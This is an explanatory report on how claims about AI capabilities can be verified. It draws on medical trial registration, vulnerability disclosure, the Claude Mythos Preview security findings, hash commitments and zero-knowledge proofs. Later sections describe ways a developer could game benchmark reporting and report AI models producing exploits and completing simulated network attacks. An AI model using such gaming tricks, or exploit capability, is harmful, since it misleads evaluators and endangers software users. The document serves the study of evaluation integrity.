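Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, made the claim less precise, because "drives" suggests more independence than the definition of AL4 allows. In the article, the reporter Ghaffary called the figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* was more precise and pointed out that Anthropic was not claiming that Claude could build its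 successor alone. It also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Ratings by a model are easier to trust when there is something to check them against. For a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort working sessions by type and compared the labels with automatic records. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. No automatic record shows who led a piece of research, so checking the index would require human judgement.

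Surveys of a company's own staff can also be weak evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees about their use of its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and added that its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Sample size matters even when the answers are unanimous. If a company asked 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 16 said no, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

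Readers have little else to compare these figures with. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, which is patchy. An internal index is therefore better than no data, but it would be considerably more informative if outsiders rated a random sample of the same work records and the company published how closely their ratings matched the model's. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other developers could reproduce the measure and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the index, which would give them the access to rate such a sample.

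## What did medicine learn from hidden trial results?

Drug companies test most of their own products, as AI developers do, and for decades they were largely free to choose which results doctors could read. Publication bias is the distortion that occurs when a study's outcome affects whether anyone publishes it. Outsiders struggle to measure this bias because an unpublished trial may leave no public trace. For new drugs in the United States, however, there is a fuller list, because companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. They must also file a protocol, a plan that fixes the trial's methods in advance.

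### The antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews to identify trials missing from the journals. The reviews covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturer when they could not find one. They found no article for 23 of the trials (31%).

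| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

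The articles also made the drugs look more effective. The effect size in this study is the difference in average results between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo (a dummy pill), divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' results vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

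Missing trials explain only part of that gap. In the FDA's figures, published trials had an average effect size of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall average from 0.31 to about 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41.

Much of that second increase came from 11 articles. Each trial's protocol had named a primary outcome, the measure chosen as the main test of the drug, and the result on it was not statistically significant. The articles presented another, favourable result as if it were the main one, and nine of them left out the original primary outcome. Researchers call this outcome switching. Like picking the best of several variants of a model, it favours lucky results. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one measure. If a trial records 12 independent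 measures, the chance that the drug seems to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

The drugs still outperformed placebo in the full data, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had not submitted the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

Some of the missing results had appeared in print, but less visibly. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, counted 32 without an article of their own. Of these, 23 had appeared in articles that combined several trials, and nine were completely unpublished. But readers could find the individual result on the original question for only 22% of the trials that appeared solely in combined articles.

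Antidepressants were not a special case. *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples of reporting bias from 40 medical conditions.

### Tamiflu

The FDA's reviews were detailed enough to expose the problem with antidepressants, but in the dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, independent reviewers needed much fuller documents. Governments had stockpiled the drug, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, questioned a favourable conclusion by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. He pointed out that the conclusion relied on an article combining ten company trials, eight of which had never appeared in a journal.

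Tom Jefferson, Peter Doshi and other Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the underlying clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators, and spent about four years obtaining them. A single report can run to thousands of pages and normally includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results. The European Medicines Agency released some of the reports, and in 2013 Roche agreed to hand over full versions.

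The reviewers based their 2014 review on these reports instead of journal articles. They concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Dobson and colleagues disagreed in The Lancet in 2015. They analysed data on individual patients from Roche's trials and reported that those with confirmed influenza had fewer chest complications and hospital admissions if they were given Tamiflu. Specialists still disagreed after they had access to the evidence, but they could now argue about how to analyse the trials instead of guessing what the unpublished ones contained.

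### How the rules changed

By then, other cases had already led to new rules, and in some of those cases companies had held back evidence of harm. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes how GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over its antidepressant paroxetine. The company had suppressed trial results showing that the drug increased suicidal thoughts in children.

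In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance, by entering its design and planned outcomes in a public, dated database. The rule took effect in 2005. The US government had opened one such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. The registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), an update of the 2008 study.

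Registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 therefore required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to post results as well as register. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) explains that the law covers most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase and that results are generally due one year after the primary completion date. Sponsors must submit tables showing how many people entered and left the trial, participants' characteristics, the primary and secondary outcomes, and any adverse events. The National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this duty applies even if the FDA never approves the product. Sponsors that fail to comply risk fines and the loss of government grants.

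A 2014 European regulation also requires sponsors to make results available within a year. Also in 2014, the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical study reports that companies submit with their applications, after removing personal data and commercially confidential passages. It released the first reports in 2016, suspended most of this work in 2018 during its move from London, and resumed it in 2023. Reviewers can therefore download, for many newer drugs, the kind of document that the Cochrane team spent years trying to obtain.

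Regulators also see evidence that they don't publish. The FDA receives raw data with each application, and its statisticians use them to check the company's results against the methods in the protocol, which makes it hard for a company to switch outcomes. But this confidential check protects the FDA's own decision, not doctors who rely on journals. The FDA had judged only about half of the antidepressant trials positive, while the journal articles suggested that nearly all were. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team got paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had requested them under freedom-of-information law.

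A regulator can correct the public record without releasing everything it has seen. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters in which it refuses to approve drugs, with redactions to protect intellectual property. According to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, the agency has published more than 200. An investment analyst told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA rejected a drug, because the letter would contradict them.

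### Did fewer trials look positive?

If registration prevents researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, fewer trials should report success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

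Outcome switching could account for much of the difference. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome improved significantly, so the researchers might have claimed success in those trials if they had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results. Tougher comparisons with effective older drugs probably don't explain the difference, because Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had barely changed.

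However, every registered trial was also recent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the funding institute had become more closely involved in the trials. Null results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

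The funding dates are another difficulty. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Their researchers could have registered the outcomes before seeing the results, but not before the projects began. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

The 2022 antidepressant study measures publication bias more directly, because the FDA's files show how the trials turned out in both periods. Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The overall effect size was inflated by 0.05, down from 0.10.

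Five of the six trials that never appeared in a journal tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could strongly affect the result. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but add that lawsuits and published criticism might have changed companies' behaviour anyway.

### Late and missing results

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined more than 4,000 trials that were due to report, to check whether sponsors obeyed the 2007 law after its detailed rules took full effect in January 2018. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished* (2020). HealthExec reported that 1,523 trials still had no results by September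 2019. Companies were more likely to meet the deadline than universities and other non-government sponsors outside industry.

DeVito and colleagues checked every trial in the register that the rules covered, so they did not have to extrapolate from a sample. Their method shows who failed to report, but not what the missing trials found or whether the posted results were accurate. They attributed the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the US government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines but had not done so.

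Enforcement has since become more active. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. By its internal count, 29.6% of the trials that probably had to report had no posted results, BioSpace reported. This is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two counts may not cover comparable trials. According to the campaign group TranspariMED (2026), the reminder was the first time the FDA had contacted most of the institutions about this duty. In October the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

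In France, public institutions report trial results much less often than companies do. Among trials completed there in 2021, registries contained results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Companies may report more because they need the regulator's approval to sell their products, though many also have staff who specialise in such paperwork.

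### Switched outcomes

A sponsor can meet the registry's deadline and still present a different outcome in a journal. To find out how often this happens, a team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The team compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, with its registry entry. If the researchers had changed an outcome and disclosed the change, the team counted it as correctly reported.

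Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid undeclared discrepancies.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet published most of its letters, but after an average delay of 150 days. The New England Journal of Medicine replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Annals of Internal Medicine suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results.

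A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, or that the trial's conclusion was wrong. Many of the 58 trials may have had only minor discrepancies, since one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to count. More seriously, 13 of the 67 articles left out at least one planned primary outcome. Using a registry properly also takes a lot of work. Each trial took one to seven hours to check, and the journals had evidently not done this before publication.

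### Registered reports

When a journal reviews a registered report, it decides in principle whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This gives researchers less reason to switch outcomes, because they don't need a positive result to get published.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology that also included studies with ordinary advance registration. The gaps were smaller, at 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other.

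Researchers choose whether to use registered reports, so the gap in Scheel's study may not come entirely from selective reporting in ordinary papers. They may prefer a registered report when testing a doubtful claim or repeating someone else's experiment, and such studies would produce fewer positive results in any format. To separate these effects, a journal would have to assign similar studies to the two formats at random.

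The lower success rate doesn't seem to reflect poorer work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports scored much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

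### Would registration work for AI tests?

An AI developer could register a capability test in much the same way. Before the run, Halden could record which 200 faulty programs Rook would attempt, how many tries it would have at each, and what would count as a success. Some researchers have written registration protocols for AI tests, but medicine had advantages that the AI industry lacks.

Trial registration spread in medicine because researchers wanted to publish in leading journals, and companies disclose their data to the FDA because they want to sell drugs. An AI developer can announce a result on its own website and can often sell a model without first proving to a regulator that it performs as advertised. The better reporting by companies in the United States and France is consistent with this kind of pressure having an effect.

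The 2007 law applies to the trial, not to the approval of the product. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to register certain tests and post the results, whether or not a model needs a licence. The American experience suggests that such a law would need active enforcement from the start. Without a law, large customers, investors and benchmark organisers could still insist on registration, as the medical journals did. They would need to act together, because a developer could otherwise take its results to whoever had the weakest requirements.

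Another objection is that AI models change too quickly. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may update a model every week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how AI affects people's performance, finds that even the medical reporting standards adapted for AI assume a fixed treatment. It recommends using the same model version throughout a study and treating the finding as evidence about that version and setup, not about AI in general.

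This narrows the claim but doesn't prevent registration. Many AI tests take hours or days instead of years, so a developer can register a short plan just before each one. A developer that releases models often could instead register a standing plan to run every new model on the same test, with one attempt per question, and publish each score. If it then published no score for one of the models, outsiders would notice.

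Developers may also object that much of their work is exploratory, so they don't know in advance what they are looking for or when they will stop. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for machine learning that allows this kind of work. Before training, researchers register the question, the data, the measure of success and the models they will use for comparison. They can then train and adjust their models as often as they like. After choosing a final model, they register again and run it on the test data once.

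An example from their paper shows why the measure of success should be chosen before the results are known. Researchers tried to predict how often a social media post would be shared. When they predicted only whether it would be shared at least ten times, their model was right nearly 100% of the time, largely because few posts reach ten. When they predicted the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A developer who chose the measure after seeing both results could truthfully report the more impressive one.

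Hofman and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to try the method in an exercise and interviewed them about it. Several might have produced biased estimates if they had not followed the plan. This suggests the method can prevent some mistakes, but a small interview study can't show how much it would improve published results.

Advance registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so many people know about it. An AI developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the plan in the morning. It could also register ten plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, since the usual registration websites allow researchers to keep a plan private. The registration date therefore doesn't prove that the plan was the only one or that it came before the test.

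An outside organiser can close much of this gap by keeping the test answers secret. Hofman and colleagues describe competitions in which teams train their models on public data and submit predictions that only the organiser can score. If the organiser also published every submission and its score, a developer could not make trial runs on the real test without leaving a record.

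## How does computer security establish findings that are dangerous to publish?

Publishing a flaw in widely used software can endanger people, because a description detailed enough for an outsider to check the flaw may also be detailed enough for a criminal to use it. Security researchers have faced this problem for decades, and many now delay publication until users have had a chance to protect themselves.

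### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers call a flaw that an attacker could use a vulnerability. Under coordinated disclosure, they handle it in five steps:

1. The finder privately sends a technical description to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that maintains the software.
2. The vendor tries to reproduce the fault on its own machines.
3. The vendor writes a fix and distributes it to users.
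4. An authorised body gives the flaw a public identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
5. The finder publishes the technical details some time after the fix, or when a deadline passes.

If a vendor doesn't respond, the finder can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify a report before deciding whether to take it on. This adds a check by people who neither found the flaw nor sell the product.

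Project Zero, a Google team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix by then, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero (2019), whose FAQ has the current wording). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may change the date in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or a fix requires changes to an established standard.

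Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) announced the change as a trial and said each notice would name the vendor and product and give the dates of the report and the deadline. He wanted to shorten the delay when one company's fix has to pass through other companies before it reaches users. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. For outsiders judging the team's work, the notice works much like registering a clinical trial, because it puts a dated claim on record before anyone knows how the vendor will respond.

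Some researchers prefer full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, so withholding the details leaves only users uninformed, and that vendors have little reason to hurry without public pressure. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also accepted that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. Supporters of delay reply that immediate publication informs many attackers who did not know about the flaw, before users have a fix to install.

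The better choice depends partly on how likely it is that somebody else has found the same flaw, and AI tools probably make this more likely. They also make it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and now happens much faster.

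A fixed disclosure deadline prevents the vendor from keeping the finding secret indefinitely, and it prevents the finder from making a claim without ever showing the evidence. AI developers that withhold a capability result usually set no deadline for disclosing it.

### What a fix shows

Outsiders often get good evidence before the deadline, because a vendor's fix suggests that the finding was real. The vendor knows the software well and can usually reproduce the fault. Fixing it takes engineers' time and means admitting to customers that the product was unsafe, which a vendor is unlikely to do for a flaw that doesn't exist. If the software is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix.

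A fix is stronger evidence that a flaw existed than that it was dangerous, because vendors also repair minor faults. The fix also doesn't show whether an AI model or a member of staff found the flaw.

### The claims about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at computer security. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic (2026) said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

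Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a technical account on the same day. They could describe only a few of the flaws, because more than 99% were still unpatched. One was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found this fault cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight.

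They also reported that the model had produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) 181 times in a test based on the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Readers had to rely on Anthropic for these figures and for its statement that the model had found almost all of the flaws without human help after the first prompt.

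The claim of "thousands" rested on an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the findings that looked most serious for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

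On 22 May Anthropic reported a larger review with less favourable results. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. Anthropic still expected a total of nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, which is consistent with the earlier claim of "thousands".

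### What vendors confirmed

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provided some of the strongest confirmation. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its engineers ran the model themselves in their own harness, so they could confirm both that the bugs were real and that the model had found them. They also made 12 bug reports public, although they normally keep such reports private for several months after a fix.

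Counting public CVE records would have given a very different total, because Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under shared records. In Firefox 150, three CVE records covered 316 of these bugs, including some found by other means.

Mozilla also explains that a high rating doesn't mean anyone has a usable attack. It bases the rating largely on the kind of crash a bug causes, generally without building an exploit. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence.

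The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed by Mythos Preview. It reported five problems in their code, of which they confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. He doesn't dismiss AI tools in general, and in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) he describes how the security reports curl receives went from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" around March. Curl is one of the world's most heavily audited programs, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

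Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that all its Claude models have found across open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, creating a dated record outside Anthropic's control. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
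| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |

If maintainers have a long backlog, few fixes after seven months are only weak evidence against the claim. Suppose half of a finder's reports are real, and maintainers have so far fixed 12% of the real flaws and changed the code in response to 1% of the false reports. A report that led to a fix then has a 92% chance of being real. A report without a fix still has a 47% chance, slightly below the initial 50%.

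The outside firms have reviewed more findings than have been fixed. By November they had examined 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It also gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rate may not apply to the other 31,590. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check.

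For the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public records about five months after the launch. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic told them. Those flaws were probably real, but Anthropic's reports did not lead to the fixes.

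### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. Its main test was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

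Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute a newer version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version.

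Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the gap between 3 and 6 successes about 37% of the time. The success on the second simulation is further evidence of a real improvement.

The test's advantage is that people outside Anthropic designed it, ran it and reported the failures. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test also didn't check Anthropic's count of flaws in real software.

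### What sceptics said

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that Anthropic's 244-page system card contained no count of previously unknown flaws, no list of CVE records and no false-positive rate. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected to Anthropic expecting people to trust it without seeing the details.

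Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the claims with the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about how well the model exploits flaws and how well it finds them. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on a scale that combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation. Epoch AI noted that some people who had rated the model no better than GPT-5.5 had looked at tests of the earlier version.

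It was less clear that the model was much better than other models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one in a large program. The fixes are therefore much stronger evidence that the flaws exist, as Anthropic claimed, than that only Mythos could have found them.

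### Commitments

Readers in April needed evidence before the fixes were out, so Anthropic gave them a limited form of it called a commitment. This is a published fingerprint of a hidden text. Once the text is released, readers can use the fingerprint to check that the text existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since.

The fingerprint is a hash, which a function such as SHA-3 computes from a text of any length. The hash has a fixed length, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

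Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, wants to record in March that "Rook repaired 180 of 200 programs" but keep the score secret until June. If it publishes the hash of that sentence alone, a competitor who guesses the wording can compute the hash for every score from 0 to 200. One of those 201 hashes will match the published one and reveal the score.

Halden can prevent this by adding a nonce, a secret random number, before it computes the hash:

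H = SHA-3(nonce + sentence)

A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a competitor who tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all for a single score. In June Halden publishes the sentence and the nonce, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from March. If they match, the sentence existed in March and Halden has not altered it since.

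The match proves the date only if Halden could not have backdated the hash. A hash on Halden's own website is weak evidence, because Halden controls the page. Halden could instead send the hash to a public mailing list or print it in a newspaper.

A commitment also doesn't show that the text is true. Halden may have invented the score, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind a hash could be empty.

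A commitment also doesn't show that no others were made. Before testing Rook, Halden could publish 201 hashes under different names, one for each possible score. After the test, it could open only the hash for the correct score and appear to have predicted the result exactly. One remedy is to list every commitment in a single public place and promise to open them all by a fixed date. Readers can then ignore hashes published elsewhere and be suspicious of any listed ones that remain unopened after that date.

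### Anthropic's hashes for unfixed flaws

Anthropic published such hashes for unfixed flaws. The April post gave SHA-3 hashes of documents about flaws and exploits in browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

Anthropic has since set up a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November, including some for flaws it had not yet reported to the maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check them. When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the original document, and a reader can compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. The listed contents of these documents don't include a nonce. This probably matters little, because each document normally contains a detailed description that an outsider could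 hardly guess word for word.

The dates are a bigger weakness because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, by the time he examined it. To prove when a hash appeared, a reader would need an independent copy of the page from that time.

Anthropic's rules make it harder to discard failures unnoticed, because the company never removes a hash and it marks abandoned entries as withdrawn. Garrity counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's reported rate of valid findings. These counts don't show whether the rate is wrong, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the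 hash and the date, so they cannot tell a corrected document from a false alarm.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment has little use if the text must stay secret permanently, because nobody can check the text until the author reveals it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else.

In a simple example, Ana has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours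 differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

To prove something about a computer program, the prover commits to a record of the computation and then answers random checks on it. In many versions a hash of the commitment selects the checks, so the prover can publish one file that anyone can verify later.

In March 2026, Google's Quantum AI team used such a proof for a withheld result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems and which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. The team estimated that one design for attacking a common 256-bit version would need at most 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory) and 90 million operations called Toffoli gates. A second design would need up to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing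 quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* confirms that the team kept the designs, known as circuits, secret and published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the estimates.

Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable use of the technique in principle, for a disclosure problem that has no good precedent. But a proof about a circuit cannot show that anyone will be able to build the machine to run it. The team's conclusion that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes also depends on assumptions about how fast future hardware will be.

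Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company found mistakes in the code that Google had used to produce its proof. About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits used those mistakes to publish its own proof, which seemed to beat Google's results on every measure but involved no advance in quantum computing. Google corrected the code, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Anyone who relies on a zero-knowledge proof therefore has to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

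Other researchers reproduced and improved the secret circuits within about two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Their work supports Google's estimates without relying on its code. It also suggests that withholding the circuits gave defenders only a short head start.

### Proving a test score

A developer could use the same technique for a benchmark score. Halden would publish a commitment to Rook's weights, the numbers that define the model. It would then prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with those weights had attempted the 200 programs under stated rules and repaired 180. Readers would learn that the score was right but not how the model achieved it, whereas someone checking a formal proof can see every step.

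An outsider should choose the 200 programs after Halden has published its commitment. If Halden sees the programs first, its "model" could be little more than a stored list of 180 repairs, and the proof would still be valid. Even with this order, Halden could commit to 27 variants and prove only the best score, so it would also have to list every variant it entered.

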